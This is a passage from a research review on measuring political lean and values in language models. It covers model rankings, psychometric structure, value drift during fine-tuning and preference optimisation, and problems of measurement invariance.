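Calling a model "biased" still assumes a centre, because the word describes distance from neutrality rather than from the average model. This does little harm here only because all 20 models leaned left, so the most biased were also the furthest left. The averaging also makes the order of any two models depend on which other models are included. Adding a model with an extreme score on one method would increase that method's standard deviation, so the method would count for less in comparisons among the other models, and two of them could swap places. The published ranking has no scores or margins, so readers can't tell whether the models in 10th and 11th place differ meaningfully. Rozado says that a different mixture of methods might have produced a different ranking.

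Four of the five models ranked least biased have only 2 to 7 billion parameters. Rozado points out that base models may score closer to the middle because their replies are often incoherent. The same could be true, to a lesser degree, of small conversational models, in which case the ranking would partly reflect how coherently each model writes.

The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, published the report. The institute's politics are a reason to check which phrases and public figures the report uses, and Rozado has made his prompts and the models' replies public so that others can do so.

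Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, reject a neutral reference point. They argue that what counts as neutral is itself a product of culture and ideology, and set out to map the differences between models without saying which is biased. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures rather than fill in a political questionnaire. They prompted each model with "Tell me about" and a name, in whichever of the six official languages of the United Nations it supported. In a new conversation, they showed each model its own description and asked what the writer probably thought of the person, on a five-point scale from "very negative" to "very positive".

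They labelled each figure with tags for political positions, such as support for or opposition to the European Union, and averaged each model's ratings for each of the 61 tags. To compare languages, they subtracted each tag's average, since some kinds of politician are popular everywhere, and then each language's average. They did the same for regions. After these subtractions, a positive number means only that a group of models rated one kind of politician higher than the other groups did.

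The models differed most along a range from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Buyl and colleagues found Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok at opposite ends among American models answering in English. Gemini was relatively favourable to figures associated with inclusion, equality and sustainability, and Grok to those associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. Among Chinese models answering in Chinese, Alibaba's Qwen was more favourable to figures who supported the United States and Europe, and Baidu's model to those who supported China and Russia.

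This method is closer to ordinary use than a forced choice is, but it doesn't remove model-specific error. Each model rated its own descriptions, so a difference between Gemini and Grok could come from how they describe a politician or from how they judge the tone of a text. A single model rating all the descriptions would also have had biases, but the same ones for every text. Buyl and colleagues acknowledge that the sample also has too many Western figures, especially Americans, and too few Africans.

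Both projects put a Gemini model at the progressive end of the American models and a Grok model at or near the other end, although they tested different versions. They disagree about OpenAI's GPT-4o. Buyl and colleagues found it ideologically similar to Grok, while Rozado put it among the four most left-leaning models and Grok Beta among the two least left-leaning. We would expect this pattern if each method had a moderate error, large enough to reorder models in the middle but not to swap the extremes.

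### A reliable order of something else

A ranking that stays the same under every change of wording and format may still order the models by something other than their values. Human respondents differ in how readily they agree with statements or present themselves in a good light, and models may differ in ways that have no close human counterpart.

Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, looked for such a difference by giving 45 questionnaires to 50 models. The questionnaires cover personality, emotion, mental health and social attitudes, and include measures of Schwartz's values, moral foundations and right-wing authoritarianism. The models saw one item at a time and replied with a number. For each questionnaire, the researchers reduced a model's answers to one score, using weights derived from the models' own answers instead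 of the official scoring rule. They then applied principal component analysis to the table of 50 models by 45 scores, which finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models, then the next most variable combination uncorrelated with the first, and so on.

The first component explained 47.1% of the variance between models and the second 12.0%. If the scores were random, the first component of a table this size would explain roughly 8%. Thirty-two of the 45 questionnaire scores correlated with the actual first component at more than 0.5 in absolute value. So if we know where a model stands on a mindfulness questionnaire, we can make a fair guess at where it stands on many questionnaires about quite different things.

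Plisiecki and colleagues call this component the "Pinocchio dimension" and interpret it, in part, as a model's willingness to claim inner experiences. They offer three kinds of evidence:

- Items about bodily symptoms and emotional distress tended to correlate positively with the component, although an analysis of the items' wording explained only about 7% of the differences between items.
- The researchers also asked the models to answer as a typical human would, which lets a model describe feelings without claiming them as its own. They then built a score from the items on which models disagreed less in this condition. It correlated at 0.86 with the component.
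- Three psychology students who didn't know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties, and the researchers could match 289 of them to the component. Items that attribute an inner life to the respondent correlated more positively with the component. Items that most people would find it desirable to agree with correlated more negatively, and this second relationship was the stronger one.

A model with a high score therefore tends to accept statements about having feelings and to give less socially desirable answers. Cohere's small Command R7B had the highest score, 8.05, and GPT-5.4 Pro the lowest, −10.34. GPT-5.4 scored 1.42, so models from one developer can be far apart. The researchers suggest that post-training may have produced this dimension by teaching models to be agreeable and not to present themselves as human, but they have no direct test of this. Their interpretation is also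 incomplete, because the six rated properties together explain only 22.1% of the variation in how strongly items relate to the component.

A stable difference between two models on a values questionnaire may therefore come from how each was trained to talk about itself. For example, a model that avoids comparing itself with people may rate all of Schwartz's portraits low. Subtracting the model's average rating from each of its ratings would correct for that, but not for a tendency to choose the socially desirable answer, which affects some values more than others.

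The objection may be weaker for the Political Compass, because a statement such as "the rich are too highly taxed" doesn't require a model to claim a feeling. Some of the 45 questionnaires covered political attitudes, such as right-wing authoritarianism and support for inequality between groups, but none had an economic left–right axis, so they can't show how much the common component affects scores on such an axis. The scoring also kept only one dimension of each questionnaire, which may have strengthened the common component. Social desirability could still matter, since models may learn that some political answers are more acceptable than others. But it is less clear here that the learned preference is a measurement error rather than the political lean itself.

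We can test what a ranking measures by checking what else it predicts. Sakhawat and colleagues had their 26 models rate the political slant of 1,063 news articles, and compared the ratings with labels that media-monitoring organisations had given to the outlets. The models' scores on the three questionnaires did not significantly predict their errors. Economic scores showed no sign of a relationship with errors on right-leaning articles (p = 0.86). The relationship between cultural progressivism and the difference in accuracy between far-right and far-left articles was closer to significance (p = 0.07). With only 26 models, the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship, and a model can have political preferences and still recognise slanted writing. Voting is closer to what a political questionnaire is supposed to measure, and in Barmettler's study the questionnaire rankings did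 not predict how models voted on Swiss referenda.

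## The case for trusting only changes within one model

After a round of training, a model still has the same architecture, the same pretraining and many of the same habits when answering questions. Models from two developers may share none of these. A researcher who doubts a questionnaire's placements and rankings can therefore still trust it to show which way a model moved between two *checkpoints*, copies of the model saved at different points in training.

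The argument depends on how similar the two copies' errors are. Suppose that the model-specific error in each score has variance $\sigma^2$, and that the two models' errors have correlation $\rho$ across conditions. Leaving out random noise, the error in the difference between their scores has variance

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

If two models react to prompts independently, the correlation $\rho$ is 0 and the difference has twice the error variance of either score. If $\rho$ is 0.9, as it might be for closely related models, the difference has only a fifth of the error variance of either score. But training can lower the correlation, which increases the error variance of the difference.

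Any systematic difference between two checkpoints of one model must come from the training that separates them, as with Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3. This inference is weaker for successive products such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2, because the developer may have changed the pretraining as well.

Early comparisons treated post-training as a single step. *Do Political Opinions Transfer Between Western Languages?* (Weeber, Ceron and Padó, 2025) summarises a 2023 finding by Santurkar and colleagues that models trained to follow instructions leaned further left than base models. Santurkar and colleagues suggested that this was because the crowdworkers who wrote the training examples tended to be young, well educated and liberal. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024) compared three base models with their post-trained versions on open questions about Joe Biden and Donald Trump. All of them favoured Biden, the post-trained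 versions more strongly, but the comparison could not show which part of post-training caused the increase.

### Following a model through post-training

In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested checkpoints throughout post-training to separate the effects of its stages. They started from four base models: Meta's Llama 3 with 3 and 8 billion parameters, and Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion. They first fine-tuned each model on example answers from one of two public datasets. WildChat contains real conversations between people and GPT-3.5, and Alpaca contains tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model generated. They then applied preference optimisation, using pairs of responses with one marked as better.

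The researchers used 550 open questions, 50 on each of 11 topics such as immigration, abortion and the death penalty, adapted from prompts that people in 75 countries had written for chatbots. Each checkpoint answered every question five times, and GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Two of the researchers checked 100 of these classifications and agreed with 92%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o in 93% of 25,000 cases.

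Averaging over a topic's questions gives three numbers for each checkpoint, written $v_t(T)_s$ for checkpoint $t$, topic $T$ and stance $s$. *Drift magnitude* is the change in one of them between two checkpoints:

$$M_s(t,t') = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s$$

*Drift time* is the fraction of a training stage's steps that pass before the number comes within the 95% confidence interval of its eventual highest or lowest value. A drift time of 0.09 means the number entered that interval in the first 9% of the stage.

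Fine-tuning on example answers had large and fast effects. On immigration, WildChat raised the smaller Llama's neutral share by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Alpaca left the neutral share almost unchanged (+0.01) and raised support by 0.15. Neither dataset was meant to teach political views, but these differences match their relevant examples, which were 72.3% neutral in WildChat and 67% supportive in Alpaca.

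But the move towards neutrality may not be a change in values. Bhatia and colleagues sampled 500 neutral WildChat examples and found that 62% were refusals and 38% gave a balanced discussion. A model that learns from these refusals to decline questions about immigration will count as more neutral on immigration. The training changed the response style itself, so comparing two checkpoints doesn't remove its effect.

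For preference optimisation, the researchers used two common datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, and three algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) trains a separate model to score responses, then rewards high-scoring responses while penalising departures from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the scoring model and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as a reference. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) also drops the reference, and mostly stops adjusting the model once the preferred response leads by a set margin.

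Bhatia and colleagues conclude that these datasets cause little or no drift. They attribute this to a small "value gap", meaning that the preferred and rejected responses usually take the same stance and differ in tone, length or style. Their UltraFeedback figures vary more than this conclusion suggests. The table gives the change in support minus the change in opposition, so a positive number means a move towards support.

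| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.04 | +0.01 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | −0.08 | +0.19 |
| Climate change action | +0.21 | −0.09 | +0.30 |

SimPO raised support for immigration by 0.18, slightly more than the 0.15 that the paper gives as an example of Alpaca's influence. DPO also moved the balance in the opposite direction from the other algorithms on two of the three topics. A claim about what "preference training" does to a model's politics may therefore hold for only one algorithm, even with the same data and questions.

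To test the value-gap explanation, the researchers built a dataset with a large gap. For each of 9,453 prompts, another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, wrote one response supporting a given value and one opposing it. The supportive response was labeled as preferred in one version of the dataset, and the opposing response in the other. The researchers first fine-tuned the smaller Llama on WildChat. DPO on the first version then made it much more supportive of immigration (+0.53), and DPO on the second made it much more opposed (+0.46). SimPO raised support by 0.15 with the first version and opposition by only 0.02 with the second. PPO changed support by 0.00 and opposition by 0.08.

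So preference optimisation can change a model's stances a lot if the training data contrast those stances. The paper also concludes that PPO largely preserves the stances learned in fine-tuning, but that seems to depend on the fine-tuning data. In the appendix figures for models fine-tuned on Alpaca, PPO training towards opposition raised it by an average of 0.36 across the 11 topics, compared with 0.27 for DPO. The appendix gives identical magnitudes for the Llama and Qwen models in this group, so at least one set is probably a copying error.

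The largest model in these experiments has 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial system. But Bhatia and colleagues cite a 2026 forum post in which Engels and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning plays a similar role in the safety behaviour of Google's Gemini.

### English training, five languages

A training effect that appears only in the wording or language used in training is hard to describe as a change in the model's politics. Weeber and colleagues tested whether effects carry over to other languages by training models in English and questioning them in English, German, French, Spanish and Italian.

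One study asked models to agree or disagree with 239 statements from European voting advice applications. It combined six versions of each statement, including paraphrases, a negation and an opposite, with 12 forms of the instruction. Sampling 30 answers to each of these 72 prompts per statement gave 516,240 answers per model and language. Of 15 post-trained models, six passed at least half of the tests for stable answers. These six showed no significant overall difference between English and the other languages, although they supported environmental protection more strongly in German, Spanish and Italian.

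The researchers then took two of the six, Microsoft's Phi-3.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, and used DPO to produce a left-trained and a right-trained version of each. They sampled 5,000 left-wing and 5,000 right-wing statements from party manifestos originally written in English and presented each with the answer options in both orders, giving 20,000 training examples. For the left-trained version, the preferred answer was to agree with left-wing statements and disagree with right-wing ones. A model therefore couldn't do well by always agreeing or always picking the first option.

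On most policy issues, training moved the models in the intended direction in all five languages. The rightward moves were larger, as one would expect of models that started on the left. After training, Phi-3.5's answers did not differ significantly between languages, but Llama 3.1's did on the welfare state after right-wing training.

The change in a model's average, $A_{\text{after}} - A_{\text{before}}$, was large compared with the change in its reaction to each language, $H_{\text{after},c} - H_{\text{before},c}$. A directional claim requires this, and here it held for languages not used in training. All five are widely used European languages, so the result may not extend to languages such as Chinese or Arabic.

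The training examples used the same instruction templates as the test, so the models might have learned only how to answer this questionnaire. To check, Weeber and colleagues asked the models to write short opinionated statements on four policy issues and had a larger Llama model rate the results. Nearly all the versions still wrote left-leaning statements, but the left-trained models' statements leaned furthest left and the right-trained models' leaned least. Right-wing training therefore moved the models to the right, but generally not past the centre, so it would be wrong to call the right-trained models right-wing.

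### Partisan training as a check on the instrument

Researchers can test a questionnaire by deliberately training a model on, say, right-wing material, because they know which way the score should move. If it doesn't move that way, either the questionnaire is insensitive or the training failed. Feng and colleagues tried partisan training in 2023. *Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that this training shifted their models' orientation and also made the models worse at tasks such as detecting misinformation. This side effect complicates the test, because a damaged model may also answer a questionnaire differently.

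The constructed data in *Value Drifts* allow a similar check on the paper's open questions. The smaller Llama and the smaller Qwen, both fine-tuned on WildChat, received DPO training in each direction on 11 topics, which makes 44 tests. In 40 of them, the balance of support over opposition moved in the intended direction. Three of the four failures concerned racism. The classifier may have confused support for racism with support for action against it, or the training may not have worked on that topic.

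A questionnaire could pass this test and still be too crude to detect small differences. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025) designed a more demanding test in *Adopting Beliefs or Superficial Mimicry?*, using five positions in US politics: progressive left, left-wing, centre, right-wing and conservative right. They trained a version of each of three base models (Phi-2, Mistral and Llama 3) for every position, first towards one side in general and then towards the specific position. The training tasks were answering political questions, filling gaps in party manifestos, ranking statements by ideology, and identifying the subjects of bills in Congress. They based the questions on 250,760 statements by 447 politicians.

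The evaluation of the trained models used political positioning tests, another ranking task and simulated votes on bills. Fine-tuning improved the models' ability to represent and distinguish the five positions, while telling a model which ideology to adopt added little. Success at ranking statements is weak evidence that the models' politics changed, since they had been trained on that task. The simulated votes are a better check because the models were trained to identify the subjects of bills, not to vote on them.

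Passing such a test shows that a questionnaire responds to political training, but the questionnaire may respond to other things too. It may also miss the incidental slant in ordinary training data, which is much weaker than partisan training. With SimPO, even explicit training towards opposition raised the smaller Llama's opposition by no more than 0.04 on any topic. An unchanged score is therefore poor evidence that the training data were neutral.

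### When training changes which answers count

Post-training often changes which questions a model answers. Suppose a model responds to ten statements, taking the left-wing side on six and the right-wing side on four. Scoring left-wing answers as −1 and right-wing answers as +1 gives an average of −0.2. After training, the model declines three of the statements on which it had taken the right-wing side and answers the other seven as before. The average of those seven answers is −0.71, so the model appears to have moved sharply left, although it didn't switch sides on any statement.

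Weeber and colleagues' study shows how large this problem can be even in a careful experiment. In their appendix, the share of valid answers falls after training from 98.1% to 86.5% in French and from 97.8% to 87.0% in Spanish, but only from 99.4% to 96.3% in English. They nevertheless say that training affected the share "only minimally". Some of the drop may come from comparing different sets of models before and after training. The researchers suggest that the models may also have refused more often, or replied in English to questions in other languages. With 13.5% of answers missing on a scale from −1 to +1, an observed score of zero could correspond to a true score anywhere from −0.135 to +0.135. That difference could reverse a small shift, though not a large one.

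### Becoming consistent or moving left

A more serious problem arises when researchers compare a base model with its post-trained version. Since random answers usually score near the centre, a model can move away from it just by answering less randomly. Suppose that a model expresses a lean of $\theta$ in a fraction $q$ of its answers and answers at random the rest of the time. If random answers average zero, its expected score is

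$$S = q\theta$$

A base model with a lean of −5 and $q = 0.2$ scores −1. If post-training raises $q$ to 0.9 without changing the lean, the score becomes −4.5. The score moves 3.5 points to the left only because the model has become more consistent.

Rozado raised this possibility in his 2024 study, noting that the left lean of conversational models could come from the pretraining data and become visible only after fine-tuning, "even if the fine-tuning process itself is politically neutral". The base models that Faulborn and colleagues tested also scored near zero, but their poor answers made those scores very uncertain. Post-trained models can have the same problem. Debevc and colleagues warn against reading scores near the origin as real centrism, particularly those of a post-trained Google model with only 1 billion parameters.

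*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* contains a stronger comparison, based on questions from two editions of a large US election survey. The base versions of Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 mostly scored within about one point of respondents who identified with neither party, while their post-trained versions scored close to strong Democrats. When the researchers reordered the answer options, the base models' most common answer stayed the same more than 85% of the time. They excluded a fourth model, Mistral Nemo, because its base version's answers depended entirely on the order. This check makes it unlikely that the three base models were simply choosing by position, but it doesn't show that they answered as decisively as the post-trained versions. The study also found that tuning changed how consistent the models' positions were.

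In *Hidden Persuaders*, the base models' preference for Biden was 69% as large as the post-trained models' on neutral questions (0.127 against 0.184), 44% as large on questions about the positive aspects of the candidates' policies, and 10% as large on questions about the negative aspects. These percentages would be similar if post-training had only raised a single $q$, so something else probably changed, although they might also differ because base models are more coherent on some types of question than on others.

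With enough repeated answers to each item, researchers can test the two explanations directly. Let $m_i$ be a model's average score on item $i$ before training, and suppose that training changes consistency from $q$ to $q'$ and moves the model's lean on every item by $d$. Then the average afterwards is

$$m_i' = \frac{q'}{q}\,m_i + q'd$$

If only consistency has changed, the items lie on a line through the origin, and each one moves further in the direction it already leaned. A real shift moves the line up or down, and some items change sides. But when $q$ is close to zero, the base model's answers contain almost no information about its lean, so the test can't recover it.

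This may be the usual situation. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (Lerner and Yvon, 2026) reports that Labat, Ollion and Yvon (2026) could not assess base models with surveys at all because the answers varied too much with the phrasing. Weeber and colleagues left base models out of their study because the models did not follow the answer format. For such models, a questionnaire provides no usable "before" score. Comparing two checkpoints that can both answer questions is much safer than starting from a base model.

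Lerner and Yvon measure a model's perplexity on texts by different parties instead of asking it questions. The better the model predicts a text, the lower the perplexity. This measure works for any base model because base models are trained to predict text. Across the eight groups in their European Parliament data, perplexities before and after post-training correlated at 0.97 to 0.99. They conclude that a model's unequal treatment of parties comes from pretraining and that post-training hardly affects it.

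This contradicts the survey results less directly than it seems to. The correlation shows that the same parties' texts remained relatively predictable, even for Google's Gemma 3, whose perplexity rose more than fourfold. A model can predict a party's language well without expressing agreement with the party, and post-training could change the opinions a model expresses without changing which parties' texts it predicts relatively well.

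### Controls

The simplest control for missing answers is to compare only *matched items*, those the model answered both times. In the ten-statement example, both averages become −0.71 and the apparent shift disappears. Researchers should still report refusals separately, because a model that starts refusing to defend one side but not the other has changed in a way that users may care about.

Scoring by answer probabilities instead of written answers keeps more of the items, because a model gets a score even if it would have written a refusal. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) used this method on 43 models, both base and post-trained. The score may mean little if the model gives the answer options a tiny total probability, or if its written answer would have been different. OpenAI's interface also showed only the five most probable tokens.

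Probability scoring doesn't solve the consistency problem, because a model that gives every option the same probability still scores near the centre. The 2023 study therefore also measured entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are equal and zero when one option has all of them. If a model's score moves left while its entropy falls sharply, greater consistency may explain the move. The scoring method must also stay the same. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (2026) lists studies that use probabilities, the ten most likely tokens or a single sampled answer, so a "before" score from one paper and an "after" score from another may not be comparable.

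A *placebo fine-tune* addresses both problems. The researcher trains a second copy of the model on the same number of examples in the same format but with no political content, such as arithmetic or cooking instructions. If this copy also moves left, the political material can't be the whole explanation. Subtracting its shift from the first copy's gives a better estimate of the political material's effect. Neutral data are hard to find, though. Even WildChat and Alpaca, which people use to teach models to follow instructions, changed models' stances on immigration, and did so in different ways.

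Training two copies in opposite directions, as Weeber and colleagues and Bhatia and colleagues did, gets around this difficulty. Suppose that training has a common effect $c$ on both copies, such as making them answer more often, and a political effect of $+d$ on one and $-d$ on the other. If their scores change by $\Delta_+$ and $\Delta_-$, then

$$d = \frac{\Delta_+ - \Delta_-}{2}, \qquad c = \frac{\Delta_+ + \Delta_-}{2}$$

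DPO training on immigration changed the smaller Llama's balance of support over opposition by +0.55 in the supportive copy and −0.52 in the opposing copy, so nearly all of the movement was political ($d = 0.535$, $c = 0.015$). On family values the changes were +0.21 and −0.02, which gives $d = 0.115$ and $c = 0.095$. A researcher who had trained only the supportive copy would have attributed all 0.21 to the political content of the data, when nearly half of it may have come from the common effect. The calculation assumes that supportive and opposing training have equally strong effects, which fails if a model already supports something so firmly that it has little room to move further.

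## The case that comparisons fail for the same reasons as placements

Some critics think that rankings and shifts deserve no more trust than placements. They argue that a questionnaire records how a model answers in one setting, and that "Mistral is to the left of GPT-3.5" depends on the setting just as "GPT-3.5 scores −3" does. On this view, researchers can make either kind of claim only about the setting that produced their data.

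The view goes back to Röttger and colleagues, who recommended "local rather than global claims" about models' values. They first reviewed 12 papers that had used the Political Compass Test on a language model. Ten forced the model to pick one of the test's four answer options, and only three tested whether the results changed with the prompt. In their own experiments, Röttger and colleagues changed the prompt in four ways and kept the test's 62 statements the same.

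### Four changes of prompt

Röttger and colleagues began by dropping the instruction to pick an option. Ten models saw the options but could ignore them. Zephyr (a fine-tuned Mistral model) and three of the four OpenAI models never gave a valid answer, and the fourth OpenAI model gave one. The two Mistral models gave the most valid answers, to 76% and 71% of the statements. The researchers then read 100 invalid answers. The model emphasised that it couldn't express an opinion in 95 of them, argued for both sides in 63, and refused to answer in only 6.

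Next they varied how strongly the prompt pressed for an answer, using four instructions that ranged from "Only answer with the label" to a warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die. The Llama 2 models followed the plain instructions but mostly stopped giving valid answers when the prompt mentioned such consequences. One version of GPT-3.5 gave more valid answers as the pressure rose, and the two GPT-4 models gave few or no valid answers under any instruction. No single prompt produced usable answers from all ten models, so these data could not have ranked all ten on equal terms.

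The third experiment tested only the two models with the most valid answers, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, on ten paraphrases of the opening question. Mistral scored −3.6 on the economic axis and −5.2 on the social axis when asked for its "perspective" on each statement, but −6.0 and −3.5 when asked how it "perceives" the statement. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 and −1.9 with "perceive", but −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state" its opinion. Both changes are larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's 2020 chart. The instability came from a minority of the 62 statements, with Mistral contradicting itself on 14 and GPT-3.5 on 23.

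Finally, they removed the answer options and asked for free text, such as a blog post or an opinion piece that takes a clear stance. GPT-4 labeled each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched human labels at least 99% of the time. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 statements in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text. Mistral did the same on 23 statements. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement.

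### The same results by kind of claim

These experiments undermine placements the most, because we can't place a model using a score that moves by two points when one verb changes.

Claims about a model's region held up better, since both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under all ten paraphrases. The free texts are less reassuring, because 67% of GPT-3.5's changes on economic statements and 70% of Mistral's went from left to right. But sorting texts into agreement and disagreement doesn't give coordinates, so we can't tell whether either model would have crossed the centre.

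We can rank Mistral and GPT-3.5 on the same wording only for "perceive", the one wording for which Röttger and colleagues quote both models' coordinates. Mistral is 4.5 points further left there and 1.6 points more libertarian. The economic order also holds across all four positions they quote, because Mistral's rightmost score (−3.6) is still to the left of GPT-3.5's leftmost (−3.2). The social scores overlap (−5.2 and −3.5 for Mistral, −4.4 and −1.9 for GPT-3.5), but only when we compare the models' answers to different questions, so the overlap isn't a rank reversal.

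The quoted positions suggest some model-specific error. Compared with the other wording quoted for each model, "perceive" moved Mistral to the left and GPT-3.5 to the right, so the size of the economic gap between them may depend a lot on the wording even if its sign doesn't. Free text seems to have affected the two models more similarly. Both disagreed more often, and on both axes most of their changes went in the same direction, so part of the effect may be shared error.

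The experiments that started the argument for local claims don't show a ranking failing, so the case against rankings relies more on the theory of measurement.

### Intercepts and loadings

Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that opposes giving human tests to models, write the answer to item $i$ as

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\xi$ is the trait, such as extraversion or economic conservatism. The *loading* $\lambda_i$ is how much the answer rises when the trait rises by one unit. The *intercept* $\alpha_i$ is the expected answer when the trait is zero, and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. Measurement invariance requires respondents with the same trait value to have the same distribution of answers, regardless of their group.

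Psychologists usually test it in steps. *Potential of large language model-powered nudges* (2025), a study of advice on saving water and energy, lists the standard three:

| Level | What must match between groups | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | which items belong to which trait | whether the questionnaire has the same structure |
| Metric | the loadings as well | how traits relate to each other |
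| Scalar | the intercepts as well | the groups' averages |

If intercepts differ between groups, "agree" can stand for a different level of agreement in each, according to *Cross-Cultural Differences in Students' Intention to Use RSS Feeds* (2015).

Take the statement "the rich are too highly taxed", scored from 0 for "strongly disagree" to 3 for "strongly agree". Let $\xi$ be a model's economic position, negative for left. Models A and B both have a position of −1 and a loading of 0.5. A's intercept is 1.5, but B's is 1.1, because its post-training made it slower to endorse any blunt statement. Their expected answers are

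$$X_A = 1.5 + 0.5(-1) = 1.0, \qquad X_B = 1.1 + 0.5(-1) = 0.6$$

B looks further left, although the two hold the same position. If we move A to −1.6, its expected answer falls to 0.7, which is still higher than B's, so the questionnaire now puts the two models in the wrong order. This happens even though their loadings are equal throughout and metric invariance therefore holds.

For an average over many items, with bars for the averages and equal loadings, the expected gap is

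$$\bar X_A - \bar X_B = (\bar\alpha_A - \bar\alpha_B) + \bar\lambda(\xi_A - \xi_B)$$

We can read the whole gap as a difference in the trait only if the first bracket is zero, which scalar invariance guarantees. The same formula applies to one model before and after training, where a change in the intercepts will look like a shift in values.

Comparisons therefore share the weakness of placements, but to a lesser degree. We have to know the intercepts themselves to turn a score into a position, but to rank two models we only need the difference between their average intercepts to be too small to reverse the order. Differences between their intercepts on single items can also cancel out. For instance, a habit of disagreeing has little effect on the score if a questionnaire balances left-wing and right-wing statements. Calculations by Debevc and colleagues show that the economic axis of the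 Political Compass is close to balanced, but the social axis is not.

### Testing the requirement on people and models

Researchers have tested invariance mostly between people and models, and mostly with personality questionnaires. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with about a million people on a 50-item test. Some items describe a trait, such as extraversion, and others describe its opposite. The researchers reversed the scores of the opposite items, then measured "agree bias" by subtracting the average for those items from the average for the rest. People averaged close to zero, GPT-4 scored 0.6, and GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 scored about 1.5.

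These numbers allow a rough estimate of how far intercepts can differ between models. If a model adds $b$ points to every answer, its agree bias is $2b$, so $b$ is about 0.3 for GPT-4 and 0.75 for GPT-3.5. On a questionnaire with no reversed items, GPT-3.5 would then score 0.45 points higher than GPT-4 on a five-point scale even if their traits were identical. If half the items were reversed, the difference would disappear.

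In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models a 60-item personality test that separates five traits in people. Each model answered it 100 times, usually with a different short description of a person to imitate. None of the models' answers reproduced the five groups of items. The researchers also fitted a five-trait statistical model to the answers, using a fit index that should reach 0.95. When each language model could see its earlier answers, GPT-4 reached 0.58, GPT-3.5 0.36 and Llama 2 0.32. Human answers to a similar test reached only 0.71, so the benchmark is imperfect. But a more detailed statistical model, with a term for the tendency to agree, fits human answers acceptably or nearly so, and the researchers could not get it to converge on any language model's answers.

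Reliability statistics did not reveal this. Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items of a scale vary together, was 0.94 for Llama 2 and 0.92 for GPT-4, compared with 0.87 for people.

Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, had similar trouble with two other questionnaires and about 400 runs of each of three GPT models. GPT-4 Turbo gave the same answer every time to some items, which ruled out factor analysis. On the questionnaire they could analyse, the expected six-trait model produced impossible estimates for GPT-3.5 and none for GPT-4. A more exploratory analysis suggested five factors for GPT-3.5 and seven for both GPT-4 and people. This hints that two models from one developer can differ in factor structure.

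Two groups can have similar average scores on a questionnaire even when its structure fits them poorly. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) compared real and simulated respondents on a questionnaire with four subscales. The fit of the basic structure across the two groups was unacceptable, but their typical scores did not differ significantly on any subscale.

We should be careful about what we conclude from these failures. Having a model imitate 100 described people produces the variation that factor analysis needs, but the structure of that variation may reflect how the model plays roles rather than how it answers by default. The results may also not apply to political statements, which are rarely about feelings.

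### Has anyone tested it between models?

Ranking models requires invariance between the models. A failure to match people doesn't rule this out, because two models could both differ from people and still share the same intercepts. In 2023, Sühr and colleagues wanted to compare groups of models but couldn't, because such a comparison makes sense only if the questionnaire's structure already fits each group.

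In their 2026 paper, Sühr and colleagues argue that researchers can't take invariance between models for granted, though they don't test it. Their example is MMLU, a large exam for language models with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. A developer who fine-tunes a model on legal texts will raise its average score, but that doesn't mean its general intelligence has increased. A political questionnaire has the same problem if one developer has trained its model on topics that many of the statements cover.

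The closest thing to a test is *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), which found five factors in the answers of 25 models to 240 items. The researchers repeated the analysis 17 times, leaving out one family of models each time, and compared the loadings using a coefficient that is 1 when the patterns are identical. In 13 of the 17 repetitions, the coefficient was at least 0.90 for all five factors. Leaving out OpenAI's four models lowered it to 0.61 for the verbosity factor. The coefficient compares only loadings, so it cannot show whether intercepts are equal, which a ranking by average score requires.

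Nobody seems to have published a test of whether intercepts are equal across models on a political questionnaire. One obstacle is that a single score per model isn't enough to tell a difference in intercept from a difference in the trait. If B answers an item 0.4 points lower than A, either could be the cause. To separate them, a researcher has to assume that some items work identically for both models, or test many versions of each model with different positions.

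Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, have data of the second kind. They trained a liberal and a conservative version of both ChatGPT 3.5 and a small Llama model, and compared these with the originals. Each of the six versions answered 105 statements 105 times. They then fitted a statistical model that estimates how sharply each statement separates left from right, and they note that statistical models of this type can detect statements that work differently in different families of language models.

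Formal tests of this kind have found large differences elsewhere. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) tested whether benchmark questions keep their relative difficulty for language models after translation from English. On average, 48% of the questions in a mathematics benchmark and 32% of those in MMLU did not keep it. These figures don't carry over to political items or to differences between models, because the questions have correct answers and the comparison is between languages. Still, they make it hard to assume equality without checking. Levy Yeyati and colleagues, who compare models' political scores across three languages, say they did not run a full test of invariance.

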